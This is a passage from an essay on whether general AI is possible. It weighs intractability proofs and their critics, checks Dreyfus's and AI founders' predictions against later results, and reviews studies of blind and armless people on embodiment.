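Landgrebe and Smith argue more directly that a computer could never be the right kind of system. They say a computer is a "logic system", built to behave predictably, and that a program running on one can model only other logic systems. Simon objects that this confuses what a process is with what it represents. A simulated storm is a process in a predictable chip, but it can still represent a storm. A simple rule can also produce behaviour that nobody can foresee without running it, as in Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid turn on or off depending on how many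 of their neighbours are on. In the review, he adds that neural networks have some of the seven features during training, when their weights keep changing and small differences can lead to different results.

As Simon states them, both arguments end with a claim about brains. To reach a conclusion about machines, Landgrebe and Smith also need their premise that emulating the human nervous system is the only way to build general AI. They say they have considered and rejected the alternatives, but this is the hardest premise to establish. Chess programs beat every human player without copying a player's brain, so emulation isn't necessary for every intellectual task. It would have to become necessary when one machine has to do them all.

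Generating a new sequence was easy because the rule was known in advance. Nobody knows a rule that generates intelligent behaviour, and most developers hope that training will find one. To show how much computation can do, Simon cites the theorem that a neural network can approximate any continuous function. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

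### Dr. Ingenia's learning problem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can. They accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, so they don't say that a machine with human intelligence is impossible in principle. They say that finding one by learning from data is "intractable", meaning that the work required grows far too quickly as situations become more complex.

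They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution, which specifies how often each pairing of a situation with a human behaviour occurs. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her memory can hold a program up to some fixed size. She has to find a program A, no larger than this, that satisfies

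Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation whose description is up to n binary digits long, A(s) is the program's response, Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of pure guessing. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. In this example, if ε(n) is 1/n² and n is 100, a success rate of 1.01% is enough. Her method needs to work only with a probability that also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

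A method is tractable if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of digits describing the situation. For a situation of 100 digits, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

The proof starts from a known hard problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples that pair a string of n digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some small, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program that small does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. This sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction:

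1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single digit as the behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If this program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is very probably no such program.
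5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no tractable method.

Like most results about intractability, this one depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) names two in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. One is P ≠ NP, which says that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't always find one quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but nobody knows a fast way to complete every puzzle as the grids get larger. The other, NP ⊄ BPP, says that finding answers to such problems stays hard even for algorithms that make random choices and occasionally err. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, so relying on them is a minor weakness.

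Van Rooij and colleagues argue that because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, their problem must be at least as hard as hers. They conclude that any AI system developers produce in the next few decades is very unlikely to resemble a human mind and is at best a "decoy". It may impress people in casual tests, but it must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers can't build the mind one ability at a time, because a quick way to make the parts and combine them would be a quick way to make the whole.

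### Which data the proof covers

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects to how the proof uses the word "distribution". In the informal story, the distribution describes how people behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. Guerzhoy points out that Dr. Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour and fail on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The method then could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction in the last step would disappear.

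The proof shows that no tractable method can learn from *every* such distribution. Guerzhoy says that computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. For instance, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of inputs and outputs don't help anyone learn the relation between them. Human behaviour is far less arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people rarely produce strings of random characters.

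To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too. It would even show that no machine can tractably learn the trivial task of separating bright images from dark ones. The neural networks succeeded because their design suited photographs, in that they looked for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A built-in tendency like this to learn some kinds of relation more easily than others is called an inductive bias.

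The objection also undermines the claim that the problem facing real engineers must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's. She has better data than any of them, but the proof requires her method to work on distributions they will never encounter. Her problem is easier in one way and harder in another, so its difficulty does not show that theirs is at least as hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding something as hard as Perfect-vs-Chance within human behaviour. They already mention a candidate, the idea that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include working through scrambling procedures like hash functions. Guerzhoy answers that the data might be much easier to learn from if they included the working on paper. If they left it out, the problem would be hard but artificial, like predicting messages in a code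 whose secret key nobody has recorded. People can't learn to break codes by example either, so failing to do so would hardly keep a machine from general AI.

Children raise a further difficulty for the theorem's wider reading. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. If so, a child's brain has a computational method for acquiring human behaviour in only a few years. The proof doesn't exclude this method, because the method would fail on most of the artificial distributions. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children don't learn only from samples, since they also act, get responses and start with a brain shaped by evolution. That suggests an engineer needs the right starting point and the right kind of experience, but the theorem gives no reason to think an engineer couldn't provide them.

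Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. His workshop paper of the same year adds an argument from evolution. He argues that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is too quick, because evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, and even a process that needs more resources than any engineer has might succeed once on that scale. Evolution also didn't work by copying examples of human behaviour, so its success is little evidence of how hard it is to learn from such examples.

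Language models provide more direct evidence that human behaviour is not a worst case. A program that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would pick the one a person actually wrote about once in 100,000 attempts. Language models do far better, including on text they have not seen before. Van Rooij and colleagues would say that their theorem allows success in simple situations and predicts failure as complexity increases. But the theorem only describes what happens as n grows without limit, so researchers would have to measure how large n must be before learning fails and whether ordinary human situations are that large.

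None of this proves that machines can learn to behave as people do, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general AI to be inevitable. Developers may never find the right inductive biases. The theorem is a good argument against the view that a powerful enough learning method must succeed whatever the data are like.

### Matching a definition to a machine

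A valid proof can settle a question for good, but only the question as the proof defines it. Turing's proof means that nobody will write a program that detects every endless loop. Software companies still sell programs that detect many of them, because customers don't need a tool that works on every possible program. General AI doesn't have to be perfect either, since it has to do what people do, and people are far from perfect.

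Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can reject any perpetual motion machine without examining its design because energy is always conserved, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law. Their case against reliable models of complex systems relies heavily on a survey of the mathematical methods people have tried or proposed, and they say that a successful new one would require a greater discovery than calculus. Even if they are right that no such discovery will come, they have ruled out only a kind of prediction, which leaves open whether an engineer could build an intelligent machine without predicting the behaviour of any brain.

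In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern makes a related objection to arguments that AI will be weak because hard problems quickly come to require too much computation. Gwern says these arguments don't account for the possibility of adding resources or for how much a small advantage in intelligence can achieve. A delivery company, for example, can make money with a route through 1,000 towns that is slightly shorter than its competitors', even if it isn't the shortest possible.

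A proof about general AI itself would first require a mathematical definition of human-level ability. Guerzhoy finds even "human-level language generation" hard to formalise. He suggests one possible standard, which is that people, including experts, can't distinguish the machine's language from a person's in any context. This is an empirical test rather than a mathematical definition that a proof could use. He thinks that if anyone ever builds a system that meets the standard, they will probably do so before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

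The lack of a definition is a particular problem for critics who follow Dreyfus. To prove that no computer could have human understanding, they would need an exact mathematical description of what people can do, and they have long argued that nobody can write one.

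## Early predictions and research programmes checked against results

Neither side has a proof, so it makes sense to look at how their predictions turned out. AI has a long record, and its founders and its best-known critic both made claims that can now be checked against it.

The RAND Corporation recruited Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. According to Brey, Dreyfus's job was to evaluate the AI research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

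### The forecasts and the report

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then be computer programs or statements about them. He had some grounds for confidence, because that year a program he had written with Newell and Cliff Shaw proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic.

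Across the field, Dreyfus found early success on easy cases followed by unexpected difficulties. Machine translation was his clearest example. Researchers soon built electronic dictionaries that translated one word at a time, and five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years, but programs still couldn't use context to choose the right translation of a word. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Machines had still not proved any such theorems by 1965.

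Dreyfus explained the pattern by sorting intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. He expected them to make only a little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess, and none on open-ended activities, such as solving riddles, translating ordinary language and recognising varied patterns. Significant progress in the last two areas, he thought, would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

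In the report, Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. He objected that nobody knew the equations and that solving even the simplest of them would take prohibitively long. So he rejected the claim that people could formalise intelligence in the strong sense, as explicit rules, but his case against the weak sense rested partly on a prediction that computers would remain too slow.

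### Chess and MacHack

Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", though many people remember him as saying that a computer could never play chess. His main evidence was a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which in 1960 lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Dreyfus also explained why chess was hard for programs. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 7 in draughts. Looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess, but only 7⁶, or about 118,000, in draughts. Dreyfus argued that strong players avoid examining so many sequences by "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board before they start "counting out" moves. A program that ignores some moves to save time will sometimes miss the winning one. He called this only a practical objection in chess, because a machine could in principle work through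 the whole game.

In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. A computing newsletter printed the game beside his sentence about amateur chess. He complained that it had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. He was right that the sentence wasn't a prediction, but he had also used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was near its limit, and MacHack weakened that argument.

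IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by counting out. It examined about 200 million positions a second, while Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions for a whole move. So Dreyfus was right that people and chess programs worked differently, but wrong to expect this difference to keep programs weak. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned which moves were worth examining by playing against itself. It beat a leading conventional program while searching roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero ran on digital hardware, and its selective search looks a good deal like zeroing in.

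### Papert's reply

The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert arranged the MacHack game. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, then attacked the report in a long and often insulting memo. His most serious charge was that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that the problem had no solution. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. (If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can start in the middle and discard half of what remains at each step, so a million entries take about 20 checks.)

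Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers. He asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity of 1950s machines might manage tasks that they could not. This has proved the best point in the memo, because Deep Blue and today's neural networks both depend on far more computation than anyone had in 1965.

Papert's third objection was to the standard Dreyfus set for machines. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses would sometimes overlook a decisive fact and so do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person will also sometimes do worse than another. A machine that never overlooked anything would have superhuman intelligence, which is more than AI researchers needed to aim for.

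Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on specialised problems. An outsider might mistake that change for a lack of progress, but a field that is stuck may also break up into specialised problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government and found that no part of it had had the major impact its researchers had promised.

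### Scoring both sides

The founders kept making bold forecasts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky's claim that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". Dreyfus later reported that in 1968 Minsky had promised computers like HAL within a generation.

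| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a person had posed in the 1930s |
| Simon, 1957 | Critics will find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Probably missed, but he set no clear standard |
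| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1968 | Computers will be as intelligent as HAL | About 2000 | Missed |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No chess program can play even amateur chess | None; about the present | Roughly true, but out of date by 1967 |
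| Dreyfus, 1965 | A chess player who can consult a computer will be formidable | None | Right |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will make no significant progress on translation or varied patterns | None | Looked right for decades, then proved wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | The limit of what digital computers can do is near | None | Wrong |

Dreyfus's predictions held up well for about twenty years and badly after that. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reach a similar verdict in *AI prediction case study 2*, part of their 2014 assessment of famous AI predictions. They call his analysis astoundingly prescient for 1965 and say he was often right for the right reasons, for instance about how much trouble computers would have with ambiguous language. They think his main mistake was to push his claims too far. By the time they wrote, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable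 translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They also credit him with foreseeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, which seems generous because one beat him in 1967.

A commenter on their post argued that Dreyfus deserved less credit because he always predicted failure. If 75% of the people in a dataset belong to group A, a program that puts everybody in group A will be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. Likewise, someone who dismisses every forecast about AI will be right whenever the deadline is too early. This objection is fair for the first seven rows of the table, where a sceptic who knew nothing about computers would have scored perfectly. But Dreyfus also predicted where programs would do well and where they would struggle, and gave reasons, so he took a larger risk than someone who only says "never". Those predictions held up quite well until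 researchers changed their methods.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT built SHRDLU, a program that seemed to understand English. It controlled a simulated robot arm in a world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could tell it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU identified the block the user meant, planned the moves and could later answer questions about why it had made them. When a user told it to pick up "the pyramid" and there were several, it prompted the user to specify which one.

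This type of program worked in what researchers called a microworld, a small domain in which they could specify every relevant fact. They hoped to make microworlds more realistic and then join them until they covered everyday life. SHRDLU shows why this was difficult. Once a user told it which blocks they owned, it could answer questions about that. But nobody in its world could sell, lend or steal anything, so "own" was little more than a label on some blocks. To add buying and selling, a programmer would have to go beyond facts about blocks and add money, promises and cheating.

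Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that the plan had been wrong from the start. In their view, the worlds of business and the theatre are elaborations of the everyday world and make sense only to people who already live in it, so nobody could assemble the everyday world from them as if they were separate parts. Winograd himself lost faith in AI and began to teach Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford.

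Lighthill had a more ordinary explanation for such disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of combinations a program must search grows exponentially as facts are added, so it may work perfectly with a few blocks and be hopeless in an office, whether or not it shares our world. SHRDLU's failure to scale up doesn't favour either explanation, because both predict it.

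### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give programs common sense by entering it by hand. It is the largest attempt to formalise everyday knowledge in the strong sense. His staff wrote statements in a logical language, such as that people who are asleep don't know they are asleep. Lenat expected that after about a decade of this, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading.

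Early on, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. In a 2025 obituary for the project, the writer Yuxi Liu put the final total at some 30 million assertions, after about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc did do some useful things. When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, he saw it search a set of captioned pictures for "someone relaxing" and find three men in beachwear holding surfboards, although the caption didn't mention relaxing. Its owners later sold it for specialised work, such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records. But it never became able to acquire common sense by reading on its own.

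In 1992 Dreyfus argued that Lenat had mistaken a skill for a body of facts. People can work out whether it's possible to whistle while chewing gum by imagining it or trying it, without having stored the answer. He also thought that every new fact would make it harder to find the relevant ones. Lenat's team divided Cyc into thousands of "microtheories", so that one could include the fact that Dracula is a vampire and another the fact that there are no vampires. This avoids contradictions, but the program then has to select the right microtheory, much as Minsky's programs had to recognise a birthday party before they could use their stored information about one.

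Cyc's defenders could say it was still too small. Language models give this some support, because they acquire much of their common sense from far more text than Lenat's staff could have turned into logic. Lenat and Minsky may have been right that common sense takes an enormous amount of knowledge and wrong only about how to get it into a machine.

### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks at MIT thought the stored descriptions themselves were the problem. In the 1980s he began building robots from layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors directly to motors. A low layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, while a higher one made it wander and could sometimes override the lower layer.

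One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. It had no central plan and no map of where the cans were. One set of circuits drove it towards anything shaped like a can. The arm reached out when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Each part responded to the physical effects of what the others had done, without needing a message from them.

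Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants. They responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and didn't learn. Herbert, for example, had no way to determine whether someone who left a full can on a desk was coming back. The approach did well in its own niche, however. Brooks co-founded the company that launched the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner in 2002.

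Agre and Chapman took a similar approach in Pengi (1987), their program for the penguin game. Pengi kept track only of things like "the block I'm kicking" and "the bee that is chasing me", whereas a conventional program might have given every block of ice a name and coordinates. "The bee that is chasing me" could refer to a different bee a moment later. By their own account Pengi played badly, but it could run away from bees and get behind blocks to kick them at the bees.

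Agre had drawn on Heidegger, so Pengi was a test of sorts for Dreyfus's ideas. Dreyfus complained that the designers had fixed in advance what could matter, which is a fair criticism of Pengi because it learned nothing. But the criticism leaves open whether a program that learned its own descriptions of the kind Pengi used would have the same limits.

In 1993 Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and a torso but no legs. They hoped it would develop abilities somewhat as an infant does, by moving and interacting with people. Daniel Dennett, who advised the project, discussed making it crave human praise and company. Cog learned to turn its eyes to moving objects and reach for things it saw, and it could turn a crank, but it came nowhere near the abilities of a small child. The project ended about ten years after it began.

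In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that Dennett had blamed a shortage of graduate students and had said progress was merely slower than expected. Dreyfus answered that students would have stayed if there had been progress. This isn't a strong argument, since students also leave when funding runs out. More convincingly, he questioned the assumption that a robot with the abilities of an insect is a first step towards one with the abilities of a person. He had joked in 1965 that, by this measure, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

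Cog is an awkward case for Dreyfus as well. It had a roughly human shape and learned by acting in the world, as critics of symbolic AI had recommended, and it still failed. Nobody concluded from this that bodies are useless for intelligence. Dreyfus could explain the failure by saying that Cog's body wasn't enough like ours, just as Lenat could explain Cyc's failure by saying that it didn't have enough facts.

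### Neural networks and the 1988 verdict

People have also judged neural networks prematurely. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt trained simple networks called perceptrons to sort patterns, and claimed that they were the first machines capable of original ideas. Minsky and Papert responded in *Perceptrons* (1969) by proving that a network with one layer of adjustable connections could not do some easy tasks.

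The simplest example is the task of outputting "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on and "no" otherwise. Suppose the network gives the lights weights *u* and *v* and outputs "yes" when the total for the lights that are on exceeds a threshold *t*. It must output "no" when both are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must output "yes" for either light alone, so *u* and *v* are both greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, and the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both are on. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one light is on, another that both are on, and the output unit can give "yes" if the first is active and the second isn't.

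Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that this extension was sterile, but they thought it important to find out whether they were right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that most researchers took the question as settled, and that by 1970 hardly anyone was still funding such work. Papert had accused Dreyfus of treating the limits of one algorithm as the limits of all a year before his own book encouraged the field to do something very similar.

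By 1988 neural networks with several layers were popular again, and the Dreyfus brothers welcomed them. Their argument against rules didn't apply to networks, because a network doesn't need anyone to have a theory of everyday life. But they saw a different difficulty in how networks generalise. A network that gives a strange answer may have generalised correctly by a standard that people don't share, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who was told to keep adding 2 and wrote 1,004 after 1,000.

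Designers can prevent this by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of generalisation. But the brothers argued that such a network has the intelligence its designer built in for one context and won't adapt to others. They suggested that a network might need to have the size and structure of the human brain to generalise as people do. To learn from its own experience which responses are appropriate, it would also have to share our needs, desires and emotions and have a body like ours. They thought networks still had "a very long way to go".

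Later research has confirmed the first part of this verdict. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network trained on photographs. The network had learned to classify ordinary photographs well, but it relied much more on texture than people did.

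The results support the second part less well. Geirhos's team retrained the network on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture was no longer a useful clue, and it then chose the shape 81% of the time. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for a much larger network. Neither network had needs or a body. People had taken and labelled the photographs, so a human sense of what belongs together did reach the networks, but through data.

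Language models also adapt to context more than the brothers expected of a network whose designer had fixed its possible generalisations in advance. A model given "dog, chien" and then "cat" will answer "chat", but with the same weights it will answer "kitten" if given "dog, puppy" and then "cat". Nobody designed it for either task. This doesn't show that models generalise like people in unfamiliar situations, where there is less human text for them to learn from. But a difference between a network and a person is not in itself evidence that the network needs a body, since more data or a better design may remove the difference.

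### What a failed programme can show

Perceptrons are unusual in this history because Minsky and Papert could say exactly what was missing. Other researchers could then add it and see whether the networks improved. Nobody could do that with SHRDLU or Cyc, whose limits a critic might blame on the lack of a body, the use of symbols, the shortage of facts or the slowness of the computers. The success of language models doesn't separate these causes very well either, because a language model differs from Cyc in how it represents and acquires knowledge, how much it has, and how much computation it uses.

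If a text-trained model can answer everyday questions that Cyc could not, then answering them does not require a body, and Cyc must have lacked something else. A single success without a body is enough to show that a task doesn't require one, whereas many failures would not show that it does, because they may have had other causes.

The case against hand-written rules is stronger than the case against computation. Able and well-funded teams tried for decades to write down what people know about language, images and everyday life. Learned systems then did much better at the same tasks, and they ran on digital computers, the kind of machine that Dreyfus had expected to fail. Rules succeeded where designers could list everything that mattered. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using mostly hand-written rules to judge positions.

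## Experiments on people and language models that lack sense experience

Testing whether Cyc lacked a body it needed would require rebuilding it with one and keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do. Psychologists can come closer to that comparison by studying people who were born without sight or arms and grew up among people who have them. Researchers can also examine the internal representations of a model trained on text to see what it has learned about colours or places.

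### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think that "yellow" was a texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what blind people know about appearance. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the researchers asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, they calculated the share of each group that put both animals in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

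| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Consistency of sighted people's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column is the chance that two randomly picked descriptions of an animal's pile use the same word. If N people describe the pile and nᵢ of them use word i, the chance is Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1). When three people write "grey" and one writes "brown", the chance is 6/12, or 0.5.

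The blind and sighted groups agreed least about colour. If blind people learned how animals look by remembering what sighted people say, they should know colour best, since sighted people agree most on the words for it. Blind participants seemed instead to reason from the kind of animal and where it lives, inferring, for instance, that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape. This works quite well for shape and skin, which related animals tend to share, but badly for colour, which can differ between close relatives such as polar bears and grizzlies. When the groups sorted animals by colour, the blind group's piles followed evolutionary relatedness a little (a correlation of 0.21), while the sighted group's did not (0.03).

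Blind participants also made fewer fine distinctions. On average, they ranked animals by size in nearly the same order as sighted participants, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that only sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people to see whether they knew why things have the colours they do. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with practically all the sighted ones. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and were less sure about two books. They made the same distinction for invented objects on an imaginary island,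 such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Locke's blind person knows that marigolds are yellow but has no idea what this means, whereas many of the blind participants in this study lacked facts of that sort but understood a good deal about how colour works.

Such reasoning can mislead. Someone who has never seen a polar bear might decide that it is black so that it can absorb heat from the sun. Sight also seems to strengthen some associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

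The results are good evidence that people can reason about colour without seeing it, but much weaker evidence about a machine without a body, because people born blind still get hungry, and they handle and eat things such as bananas. Their brains also differ from sighted people's in more than the lack of visual input. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the occipital lobe, which sighted people use for vision, responds to language in people born blind. This may explain why blind people seem to understand some difficult sentences better than sighted people do.

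### Recognising actions without the limbs to perform them

According to one influential theory, people recognise what somebody is doing by unconsciously imitating it. The theory grew out of the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. If the strongest version of the theory is right, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what others do with their arms.

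Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five such people and concluded that vision alone could be enough to perceive and interpret actions, even under extremely poor conditions. They later tested three more and partly changed their minds. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, compare all eight with 27 people who have typical limbs.

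In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 actions without props, such as playing a guitar. Participants saw 14 clips of each mime, starting with the first third of a second and getting slightly longer each time. People born without arms settled on the right answer after a median of 4.3 clips, and the other participants after 4.7.

In the second experiment, participants saw only twelve moving dots, placed mostly at the actor's joints. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 in the control group. They did at least as well as the controls on 20 actions that depended on other parts of the body, with a median of 18 against 17. The eighth participant, who was also born without legs, did worse than the controls on both sets. When the researchers showed the same arm actions as ordinary mimes, everyone recognised nearly all of them.

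Experience of moving an arm seems to help people interpret arm movements, but mainly when they can't see the movements well. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently imitating a puzzling movement keeps it in mind long enough to work out what it was. Critics who draw on embodied cognition similarly expect machines to do well in familiar conditions and worse in unfamiliar ones.

However, the effect was moderate and came from eight people with very different bodies, one of whom had ordinary hands attached just below the shoulders. They may also have compensated by becoming unusually good at perceiving actions visually. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept this possibility but prefer the simpler explanation that recognising familiar actions doesn't require imitating them, partly because some patients whose brain damage impairs their own movements still recognise actions normally. *Efficient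 recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises the same possibility about people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions they have never been able to make.

### Moving a hand to judge a sentence

Other psychologists have tested whether the body contributes to understanding sentences. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from themselves. People were quicker to accept a sentence like "Courtney handed you the notebook" when answering meant moving the hand towards the body, and "You handed Courtney the notebook" when it meant moving the hand away. Many researchers took this action-sentence compatibility effect as evidence that people understand a sentence partly by simulating the action it describes.

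Glenberg and Kaschak later joined an attempt to repeat one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, with more than 1,000 people and a plan registered in advance. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports that no laboratory found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was essentially zero.

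*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that the procedure was complicated and that in almost every laboratory the results formed two clusters, one showing the expected effect and the other its reverse. The clusters may be worth investigating, but the theory predicted faster responses when the directions matched, so people who showed the reverse don't support it. The effect was already hard to interpret. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that it could come from the last words of a sentence, such as "to you", without any simulation of the whole sentence.

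A successful replication would have shown that the parts of the brain that control movement are involved when people understand sentences, but not whether a system without those parts could understand sentences in another way.

### Madeleine

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman, Madeleine, who had acted on the world far less than most of the people in these experiments. She was 60 when he met her in 1980. She had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and had never used her hands for anything. She could not read Braille, and other people had read to her all her life. Sacks found her highly intelligent and well read, and she talked fluently.

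The sociologist Harry Collins used her case against Dreyfus in 1996. He accepted that a community's language depends on its members' bodies. People who couldn't sit, for example, would hardly talk about chairs as we do. But he argued that an individual can learn the language with very little body, as long as they're immersed in the community that speaks it. On his account, computers fail because they can't become members of a community, and giving them arms and legs wouldn't change that.

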